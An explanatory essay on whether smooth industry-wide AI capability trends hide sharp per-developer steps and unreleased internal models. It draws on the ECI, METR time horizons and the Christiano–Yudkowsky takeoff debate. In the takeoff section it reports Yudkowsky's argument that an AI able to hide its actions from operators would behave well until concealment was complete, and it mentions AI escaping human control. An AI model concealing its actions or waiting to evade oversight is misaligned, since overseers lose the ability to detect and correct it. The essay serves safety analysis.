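# Whether smooth AI progress trends hide sharp steps by single developers and unreleased models

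## The question, its origins and the basic terms

Researchers who track progress in artificial intelligence often plot the best published score of any model, from any developer, as a single line over time. This aggregate trend has risen fairly steadily. However, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors each train their own models and use new ones internally before releasing them to the public. The aggregate trend can therefore look steady even when changes at one developer are abrupt, and those changes may happen months before they appear in any public chart.

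Two claims need testing. The first is that a single training run can take a developer from well below a dangerous level of some capability to well above it. The second is that an unreleased model already past that level can be in use for months while public charts show only its predecessors. Either claim could be true without the other, since a developer might improve in small increments but release none of the resulting models for half a year, or make a large jump in one training run and release the model the day training ends.

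### From training run to public release

A large language model starts as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer feeds it a huge amount of text and has it guess each next fragment. After every batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the next guesses slightly better. Engineers call the average error the loss, and it falls over weeks or months of training.

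Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or solving an equation, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. "Training run" here means the whole continuous process from pretraining through reinforcement learning. A new model generation is a model whose training run is substantially larger than, or substantially different from, its predecessor's.

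During a training run, the developer saves working copies of the model, called checkpoints, that staff can test. So capability builds up during the run, and an apparent jump is the difference in capability between two models that people actually tested or used.

Training loss has become quite predictable. In *Scaling with Collapse*, a paper from the chip company Cerebras, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied families of models of different sizes, trained with settings that practitioners use. After a simple normalisation, the loss curves of all the models in a family followed the same path. This counts against the idea that the outcome of a large run is a matter of luck. But loss is an average over all the text a model predicts, and a skill such as chaining several software flaws into a working attack affects only a tiny part of that average. Such a skill could appear between two checkpoints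 without visibly changing the curve.

Once a model has been trained far enough, internal deployment begins, and the developer's own staff and systems use the model, typically for programming and research. The developer may then give some outside customers or testers limited access. The last stage is general release, when anyone can sign up, though a model may never reach it. The release lag is the time from the first broad internal use to general release, including any period of limited access.

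### What an index and a time horizon measure

A single benchmark makes a poor yardstick for a field that moves this fast, since old tests become too easy and new ones start out too hard. A capability index gets round this by combining many. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. In outline, the method gives every model $m$ a capability $C_m$, gives every benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$, and assumes that

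expected score $= \sigma(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b))$,

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half on it. A computer fits all these numbers at once to the known results, which puts models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common, so long as other models link them. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which uses mostly internal benchmarks. Its points are not interchangeable with ECI points.

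A time horizon is measured in a more tangible unit, human working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. A horizon of four hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. It does not mean the model works for four hours. The horizon at an 80% success rate is considerably shorter.

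Neither measure tracks danger directly. An index blends many skills, and a dangerous threshold may concern just one of them.

### Step, threshold, overshoot and lag

Suppose three developers each publish a model every six months, with releases staggered two months apart, and the best public score rises 12 points a year. Developer A publishes a model that scores 100 points in January, B publishes one that scores 102 in March, C one that scores 104 in May, and A another that scores 106 in July. The industry record rises 2 points with each release, but each developer's own score rises 6 points between its releases, as A's does from January to July.

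A step is the rise from a developer's previous best score to its new model's score. C's step is 6 points, or six months of progress at the trend rate. The conversion into time matters because a point on an index has no meaning outside that index. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, similarly measures discontinuities in technology in general by the years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. It notes that choosing how to extrapolate past progress takes judgment, and the same is true for anyone who measures a step.

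A threshold is a level at which a model changes what harm is possible or what safeguards a developer needs. In this example, it is 103 points. The threshold crossing is the first time any model reaches that level, here by C's model. Overshoot is how far that first model exceeds the threshold, which is 1 point in this case. C goes from 5 points below the threshold to 1 point above it, and two months later A goes from 3 points below to 3 points above.

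Finally, if every developer has a release lag of three months, C's staff have the 104-point model in February, when the best public model is still A's, at 100 points. The internal–public gap is then 4 points. On a public chart, the crossing appears in May, three months late, and the trend line stays straight.

None of this shows that real steps and lags are large enough to matter. The example assumes that the first model over the line barely clears it, and that the developers are so close together that none stays ahead for long. The result would be different if either assumption changed, and people were arguing about both long before there was much data.

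### The takeoff dispute

The argument began as one about "takeoff", the transition from AI having a small influence on the world to AI having an overwhelming one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. According to AI Impacts, he defined a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days.

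In *Takeoff speeds*, an essay of 24 February 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected AI progress to accelerate continuously across many groups rather than through a breakthrough within a small one (Christiano, 2018). His reasoning was largely economic. Developers try to make systems useful, so they will build and sell weaker versions of any valuable capability as soon as they can. Sales attract investment and investment attracts rivals, so whoever builds a very powerful system should find that somebody built a slightly worse one not long before. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the rate in recent decades, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would feel abrupt to people living through it.

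Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, thought this was badly wrong. He went through the essay section by section in a text chat and then debated it with Christiano. The exchange took place on 14 and 15 September 2021, according to MIRI's list of the conversations, and MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 22 November.

Yudkowsky granted that every powerful technology has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have 95%, or even 10%, of the effect. His standard example was the first nuclear reactor. If each fission sets off an average of 0.999 further fissions, the chain reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows, so a small change in a continuous quantity reverses the outcome. He also thought that some measures stay smooth for reasons unrelated to the decisive event. World output combines many activities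 that hold one another back, so he expected it to stay on trend until an AI escaped human control. In an example that bears directly on testing, he argued that an AI able to hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to behave well and wait, while one able to hide all of them would not. A small gain in ability could then completely change an AI's behaviour.

The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, usually remembered for its clash over the fate of the world, also covered the narrower question about single developers. Yudkowsky described an AI system that only starts working once somebody learns a missing technique. Christiano agreed that such things happen "all the time for individual AI projects but not for sota" (the state of the art), because the leading projects have already made the easy gains. He allowed that a newcomer could improve faster and overtake them,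 but bet that it would first appear slightly behind. His view that progress is smooth at the frontier therefore did not imply that it is smooth within each company.

The release lag also came up when Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how large an advance Codex was, a programming model that OpenAI had just shown. Yudkowsky specified that he was comparing it with earlier deployed systems, not with prototypes inside OpenAI's lab. He expected prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". Both accepted that what outsiders see depends on when a company chooses to show it, so they were closer on this point than the tone of the conversation suggests.

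Christiano and Yudkowsky used the board game Go as a measurable example. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players in 2016, to general surprise. In a follow-up conversation a week after their first, Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind's strongest system stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at that rate but took roughly five. Christiano first estimated that the system was five or six years ahead of schedule, then conceded that it was about ten years ahead, after allowing for extra hardware and inflated self-play ratings. He argued that the leap happened because hardly anyone had invested in Go before a large laboratory took it up, so an industry already spending heavily should see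 no such leap. Yudkowsky replied that technologies often advance at the edges of a big field, where so few people are investing that their efforts don't overlap.

They spent hours looking for a bet that would separate their views and found it difficult. Yudkowsky later said that both would forecast the near future by extending straight lines. This limits what the steady trends of the following years can prove, because they are consistent with both views.

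In January 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, changed the terms of the argument with a model that ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The model forecasts continuous but steep progress, which the writer Scott Alexander compared to the side of Mount Everest. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

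CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, accordingly lists speed and continuity as separate factors. For a single developer the two interact, because a faster trend means larger steps even if every developer stays on it. If the trend in the invented example tripled to 36 points a year and developers kept to their six-month schedule, each step would grow from 6 points to 18.

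AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large leap above the trend convincing enough to consider one more likely than the very low base rate for technology in general, though it called the question open. That judgment is about progress across the field, so it doesn't rule out a large step by one company.

### Why a sharp crossing matters

Developers build safeguards for the models they have. They train a model to refuse certain requests, monitor for misuse, limit the model's network access, and test whether these measures work. If the next model is only slightly stronger, the safeguards may fail in small ways that staff can fix before a stronger one arrives. But if the next model is far past the threshold, the safeguards will have been used only on weaker models, and their first failure may be serious. As Yudkowsky's example of concealment suggests, good results from the weaker model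 might also be poor evidence about the stronger one.

A release lag also makes this worse because, during internal deployment, the model's mistakes may affect outsiders who don't know it exists. Software maintainers cannot patch against a capability they have not heard of, and regulators who rely on published scores will be looking at the previous model. But holding back a dangerous model also keeps it from criminals and gives the developer time to test it. How much harm a lag does therefore depends on how the developer uses the time.

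### The order of the inquiry

We first have to separate the published curve into one curve per developer, because the record of the whole field cannot show any single developer's step. We can then ask how large a step one training run takes, and try the method on a real model that many people called a jump. Next we look at internal dates, since a step and a lag can add up. Once we know the sizes of the step and the lag, we can judge when a crossing should be called sharp, and check that judgment against models that developers used or tested but did not release. Two practical choices depend on these answers: how often to test during a run, and what rules should apply between the end of training and public release.

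## Splitting the industry curve into each developer's own steps

The aggregate trend includes only the best score on each date, so it leaves out any model that failed to beat a rival's, even if that model greatly improved on the same developer's previous one. To recover one developer's steps, an analyst needs to know how steps combine into a curve and needs a list of every model each developer released, including those that never had the top score.

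### How staggered releases make a smooth record

Suppose the trend rises 15 points a year, and three developers each release one model a year, four months apart and exactly on the trend line. Developer A releases a 100-point model in January, B a 105-point model in May and C a 110-point model in September. The following January, A releases a 115-point model. Each release raises the record by only 5 points, but A's own score has risen by 15, as B's and C's will with their next releases.

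In general, let the trend rise $g$ points a year, let each developer wait $P$ years between releases, and let $n$ developers space their releases evenly. While a developer waits, the trend climbs $gP$ points, and its next model has to cover that distance at once. The record covers the same distance in $n$ instalments. So

own step $= gP$, and industry step $= gP/n$.

Most of a developer's own step is catching up to the record. Just before its second release, A is 10 points behind C's record, and just after, it is 5 points ahead. With $n$ developers, each release takes its developer from $gP(n-1)/n$ points behind the old record to $gP/n$ ahead of it, and only the gain beyond the old record appears on the industry curve.

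This is also why nobody can recover each developer's steps from the industry curve alone. A record that rises by 5 points every four months could come from three developers each taking a 15-point step once a year, one developer taking a 5-point step three times a year, or six developers each taking a 30-point step every two years. The record depends only on the trend rate and $P/n$, which are the same in all three cases.

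### When the record does jump

The smoothness depends on the spacing of releases and the number of developers. If A, B and C all released their models in January, the record would rise by 15 points once a year and stay flat in between. With only two developers, the record would move in steps of 7.5 points.

A lone leader has a similar effect. If A were 20 points ahead of everyone else, B's and C's models would never reach the record, so $n$ would effectively be one and the industry curve would be A's own curve.

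The formula also assumes that every model falls on the trend line. Suppose C's September model had scored 118 instead of 110. The record would have jumped by 13 points, because staggering releases does not reduce the amount by which a model exceeds the trend. A smooth record is therefore decent evidence that nobody has released a model far above the trend, but it is not evidence of how large each developer's own steps were.

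### How Epoch builds its index

The ECI covers enough models to try this on real data. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every steepness at one. It takes a few seconds to adjust these numbers to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

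The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or units. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would stretching the whole scale and flattening the curves to match. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, to zero and its steepness to one. The public ECI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. By mid-2026 Epoch AI was using more than 50 benchmarks.

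Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons and found a close fit ($R^2 = 0.85$), with

time horizon $= \exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58)$.

GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one ECI point is about 0.042 units. On this fit, a 5-point step roughly doubles the time horizon and a 15-point step multiplies it by ten. This rough conversion suggests that the gap between an industry step and a developer's own step in the example is serious.

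The model assumes that a single number can describe an AI system's capabilities. Ho and colleagues say this is false but keep the assumption for simplicity. In their results, for example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

Combining benchmarks into one number also smooths the curve, because a sharp jump in a single skill can look like a small step on the index. Suppose the index combines ten equally steep benchmarks, all in the range where scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability. A model that gains 30 percentage points on one benchmark and nothing on the other nine will score about the same on the index as a model that gains 3 points on each.

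### The record since GPT-4

Epoch AI refits the index from time to time as it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores shift a little. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 125.8 points in the table from around the end of 2025 and 126.2 in the one from the late summer of 2026. The scores below come from the later table unless stated otherwise, and each step is the difference between two scores.

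Between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the record rose from 126.2 to 162.5 points in 17 steps. The median step was 2 points, but two consecutive steps were much larger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day. These were the first reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The smaller o1-mini scored slightly higher and raised the record by 6.6 points. On its own, o1-preview would have raised it by 5.8 (5.9 in Epoch's July 2026 table). The full o1 added 6.0 points in December (5.9 to 6.2 depending on the edition). These two steps, 96 days apart, make up 35% of the total rise.

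Even the industry curve has a sharp stretch. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. It also reports that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch has since scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167.

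Models used to hold the lead much longer. According to a July analysis in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led for 352 days before Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead "changed hands 17 times", which suggests more rivalry than there was. In the later table, OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records after GPT-4, Anthropic set three and Google set two. Eight of OpenAI's records broke its own previous record, so the developer in first place changed nine times.

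Some of the changes are also too small to trust, because Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a new record. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch ranked Fable 5 first with 161 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro second with 160. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 Pro had regained the lead, by 161.3 to 161.0. In the late-summer table, Fable 5 leads again, by 162.5 to 161.7. The 90% confidence interval for each model is about six points wide, so the order of the two is close to random.

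### Three developers' own series

A list of industry records is a poor guide to any one developer's progress. Anthropic beat its own best score nine times between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Fable 5 two years later, but such a list omits those steps and shows a single jump of 32.5 points.

The table below shows every OpenAI, Anthropic and Google model on Epoch AI's list that beat its developer's previous best from May 2024 to June 2026. The starting points are Claude 3 Opus (126.5 points), the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo (127.6) and the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro (127.2). A dash means the model did not set an industry record.

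| Release | Developer | Model | ECI | Own step | Record step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Jun 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Aug 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o (August) | 129.1 | 0.3 | – |
| Sep 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 136.6 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Sep 2024 | Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (September) | 132.7 | 5.5 | – |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 134.3 | 4.3 | – |
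| Dec 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 135.2 | 2.5 | – |
| Dec 2024 | OpenAI | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Jan 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 136.2 | 1.0 | – |
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 7.5 | – |
| Mar 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 1.2 | – |
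| Jun 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | 145.8 | 1.2 | – |
| Jun 2025 | OpenAI | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aug 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.4 | 1.4 | – |
| Aug 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sep 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 2.5 | – |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
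| Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 3.0 | – |
| Dec 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 5.0 | – |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Feb 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 1.6 | – |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 1.0 | – |
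| Apr 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 1.8 | – |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

Half of these 30 steps did not raise the record. The largest, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.4 points, raised it by only 2.0 because about three-quarters of the gain brought Google level with o1. Anthropic's largest step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 7.5-point gain over its predecessor, did not raise the record because the model scored just under a point below o1. Seven of the developers' own steps were 5 points or more, compared with two of the record steps.

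On average, though, a developer's own step was 3.3 points and a record step was 2.3, a ratio of 1.4 rather than the 3 that the formula gives for three developers. The formula holds only if every release sets a record. If only some do, the ratio falls to roughly $n$ times the share that do, which here is 3 × ½, or 1.5.

So few did because OpenAI was close to being a lone leader. Eleven of its 12 steps set records, compared with four of the 18 steps by Anthropic and Google combined. For most of this period, the industry curve was therefore nearly OpenAI's own curve, so it showed OpenAI's steps but hid most of Anthropic's and Google's.

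The further a developer is behind the leader, the larger the step it can take without moving the industry record. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 of their units of one another, or roughly 5 ECI points. By the end of June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were less than a point apart and Google was nearly 8 points behind. Google could then have taken a 7-point step without moving the record. That step would not have taken Google to a level no other developer had reached, but it would have tested safeguards that Google had used only on much weaker models.

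The series also depends on which models an analyst compares. Several of OpenAI's entries are "Pro" models, which are enhanced versions of ordinary ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scored 161.1 points, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro but 2.4 points above the ordinary GPT-5.5. Any table of released models also leaves out those that a developer has so far kept to itself.

### Other reasons the trend is smooth

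Staggering and averaging smooth the curve once the models exist. Some of the smoothness may come from how developers build them.

A new model usually combines many separate improvements to its data, hardware, training code and settings. If $k$ independent improvements each add $\mu$ points on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the total gain averages $k\mu$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{k}$. Larger and smaller gains than expected mostly cancel out, so the scatter relative to the total is a tenth as large with 100 improvements as with one.

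This makes a step predictable but not necessarily small, since $k\mu$ grows with the number of improvements a developer saves up for one release. The argument also fails if one idea matters much more than the rest. Such ideas may still appear after a field's early years, since reasoning models arrived when AI companies were already spending heavily, and the two largest steps in the record came with them.

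Researchers' incentives may also smooth the curve. Ryan Greenblatt's *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* looks at ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which the best score had improved quite smoothly for years. Batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range during training, contributed to that progress. It was a large advance, and Greenblatt argues that modern models would be much worse without it. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the best error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt thinks the researchers stopped tuning once they had beaten the record. If so, the size of each improvement on the record partly reflects when researchers chose to stop.

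One reader of the post agreed that such incentives put more points on the curve, but saw no reason they would prevent a discontinuity just before very powerful AI. Another expected that many people would still be working hard for tiny gains on a mature technology, much as they had on ImageNet. Greenblatt replied that simple, high-impact discoveries might still come late, though he wasn't sure how much weight to give this possibility.

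He concluded that smooth benchmark trends are weak evidence for smooth progress if incentives change. That seems right for companies that use their own models. An academic gains little from beating a record by a wide margin, but a company whose staff rely on a model for their research has a strong reason to keep improving it.

### Shorter intervals and smaller steps

If the trend rate is steady, the formula implies that a developer can make its steps smaller by releasing more often. The period since mid-2024 allows a rough test. The table below shows how often each developer beat its own best score in each of two successive years, and the average step in ECI points.

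| | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 steps, average 3.7 | 6 steps, average 2.4 |
| Anthropic | 3 steps, average 4.3 | 7 steps, average 2.8 |
| Google | 5 steps, average 3.7 | 2 steps, average 4.4 |
| Industry record | 5 steps, average 3.5 | 8 steps, average 1.9 |

Anthropic's pace changed the most. It took about four months to improve on its own best model between June 2024 and February 2025, about eight weeks in the autumn of 2025, and at most 73 days in 2026. OpenAI was already releasing models often in 2024, so it had less room to speed up. After a 120-day wait between o1 and o3, its gaps were still about two months for most of 2025, then fell to between four and eight weeks in early 2026. Both companies' average steps shrank by more than a third.

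Google, by contrast, improved on its best model only twice in the second year, down from five times the year before, but the improvements were larger on average. It also released several smaller Flash models that year, none of which beat its best model. Google's steps seem to have become smaller and more frequent later. In November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) described Google as continuing to speed up its releases with Gemini 4 Neon, which was a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon.

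OpenAI next improved on GPT-5.5 Pro with GPT-6 Astra, a little over four months later. At 14 points a year, its score should rise about 5 points in that time. The actual step was also about 5 points, although the two scores come from different editions of the index.

Faster progress makes the steps between a developer's releases larger, which offsets the effect of releasing more often. At 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning, a developer that releases once a year takes 6-point steps. At 14 points a year, it has to release every five months to keep its steps that size.

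Release dates also don't reliably show when a developer made its gains. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8, too short a time to train a model 4.8 points better. Developers work on several models at once and can release successive checkpoints of one training run as separate products. A developer that split a 9-point run into three releases would appear to improve in three 3-point steps, while its staff could use a model with the full 9-point gain as soon as the run ended.

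## Measuring how large a step one training run takes

A 5-point step is hard to judge without knowing how long earlier models took to gain 5 points. Researchers usually convert the gain into time and work out how early the new model arrived, given the earlier rate of progress.

### Months ahead of schedule

An analyst first chooses a metric and fits a line to the scores of earlier models, leaving out the new one. The next job is to extend the line to the new model's date and read off the score it predicts. If the new model scores $C$, the line predicts $T$, and the line rises $g$ points a year, then

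months ahead $= 12 \times (C - T)/g$.

If the trend line starts at the previous best model, a new model's lead over the trend is the number of months its gain would have taken at the trend's rate, minus the number of months that passed between the two models. Christiano made this kind of calculation when he estimated that DeepMind's Go system was about ten years ahead.

The method comes from AI Impacts, which used it to look for sudden jumps in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 21 case studies, such as the size of ships, and 38 related trends. A jump worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress counts as moderate, and anything above 100 years counts as large. The researchers also called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the past trend.

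They found 88 jumps of at least 10 years, 39 of them large, and traced them to 63 events. According to *I. The search for discontinuities*, an update on the project, only ten of these events caused large robust jumps, and another five caused moderate ones. The remaining events, roughly three-quarters of the total, produced big enough jumps but failed the robustness test, which considers how clear the earlier trend had been.

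Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of 10 years or more, but that isn't a base rate for technology, because AI Impacts mostly investigated cases that already looked promising. Being able to choose among several metrics also gave the researchers some extra chance of finding a jump by luck. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a tip that fishing hooks became much stronger in a certain year. The researchers might then look for data on the hooks' strength, their cost, and the number of fish one hook could catch, which gives them three chances to find a jump. Anyone who searches dozens of AI benchmarks for a jump has many more chances.

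The method applies to AI better than the cut-offs do. At 14 ECI points a year, a model ten years ahead of the trend would score 140 points above the trend line, whereas the entire rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was about 41 points.

### o1-preview against four baselines

OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first two reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. The best model until then was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released 84 days earlier and scored 130.0 on the ECI. In Epoch AI's July 2026 table, o1-preview scored 135.9, a gain of 5.9 points. The table below converts that gain into time at four rates, starting each line at Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

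| Baseline | Points a year | Months of progress in 5.9 points | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry record after April 2024 | 15 | 4.7 | 2 |
| Industry record before April 2024 | 8 | 8.9 | 6 |
| Models without reasoning | 6 | 11.8 | 9 |
| Record from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 23.6 | 21 |

The first three rates come from Epoch AI's analyses, and the last is the record's 3.8-point gain in the 15 months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1-preview was either slightly early or nearly two years early, depending on the baseline.

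The starting point matters as much as the rate. If the 8-point-per-year line starts at GPT-4, at 126.2 points in March 2023, it reaches about 138 by September 2024, which puts o1-preview a few months behind it. GPT-4 was so far ahead of the trend that a line drawn from it makes progress over the next 18 months look slow. The method therefore requires a line fitted to many models rather than one drawn from a single convenient model.

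The 15-point rate has a different problem because analysts calculated it from data that include o1-preview and its successors. If a jump begins a period of faster progress, a line fitted to that period will make the jump look ordinary. Nobody could have fitted that line in September 2024. The 8-point rate is therefore the fairer test of whether o1-preview arrived ahead of schedule, and it gives a best single estimate of six months. The true figure could be anywhere from two to eleven months if o1-preview's 90% confidence interval is as wide as those of the 2026 leaders, about 3 points either way.

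The trend in OpenAI's own models gives an even larger figure. Its best score rose by only 2.9 points between GPT-4 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, or about 2 points a year, so o1-preview was more than three years ahead of that trend. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. A developer's scores can rise slowly because of what it chose to sell, and its next model built for capability will then look like a leap.

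Some sudden rises in usefulness barely show up on an index. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, each of which began with such a rise. Agents carry out long tasks with software tools, and the paper dates their era from Claude Opus 4.5 because of that model's reliability. Claude Opus 4.5 was a 3-point step on the ECI and did not set a record.

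### Effective compute and the size of a run

A developer can take a larger step by using more compute, or by finding better algorithms and data that reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data, so a run with twice the compute and three times the efficiency has six times the effective compute.

Nobody knows the second factor, the rate of software progress, well. Published estimates for pretraining range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, according to a newsletter post from Epoch AI. The post gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 and the caveat that the guess might change from one day to the next. If a developer starts a new run six months after its last, with three times the compute, effective compute rises about 9-fold on the best guess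 and 4-fold or 21-fold at the ends of the interval. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the 21-fold rise implies a step about twice as large as the 4-fold rise does, for the same increase in compute.

Small experiments may also understate how much an idea will help in a large run. The post compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At $10^{15}$ calculations, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. At 30 times that scale it was 26 times as efficient, and a simple extrapolation to $10^{23}$ calculations gives a factor of more than 20,000. That last number deserves little trust, because the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. But if the advantage of some new ideas also grows with scale, a developer that tests one in a small run and then uses it in its largest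 run could get a bigger step than it planned for.

Better data may explain even more of the progress than better algorithms. One way to get better data is distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. A developer that is behind can therefore take a large step with a small training run if someone has already built a stronger model to distill from.

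Reinforcement learning is the hardest part to measure. Estimates of software progress don't fully capture it because companies publish too little about how much compute they use for it. Model names aren't a reliable guide to training compute either. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. Yet GPT-5 set an industry record, while GPT-4.5 didn't beat OpenAI's own o1.

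### A new method can raise the level and the slope

More compute and better data tend to move a developer along its existing trend, while a new method can change the trend. Reasoning models are the best-measured case of this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such a change on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

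For each metric, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Another used one straight line for reasoning models and a separate one for all other models. Because a flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, the researchers judged the curves on prediction. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They also checked whether dropping single observations or short stretches of data changed which curve predicted best.

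On three of the four metrics, two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The result held when the researchers filled in the days between releases, which matters because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

The exact growth rate is less certain, since several accelerating curves fit individual metrics nearly as well. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that the data can't separate. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before answering, and training them to write out their reasoning. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three metrics that did accelerate rely heavily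 on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so a dangerous skill that is harder to grade might not have jumped.

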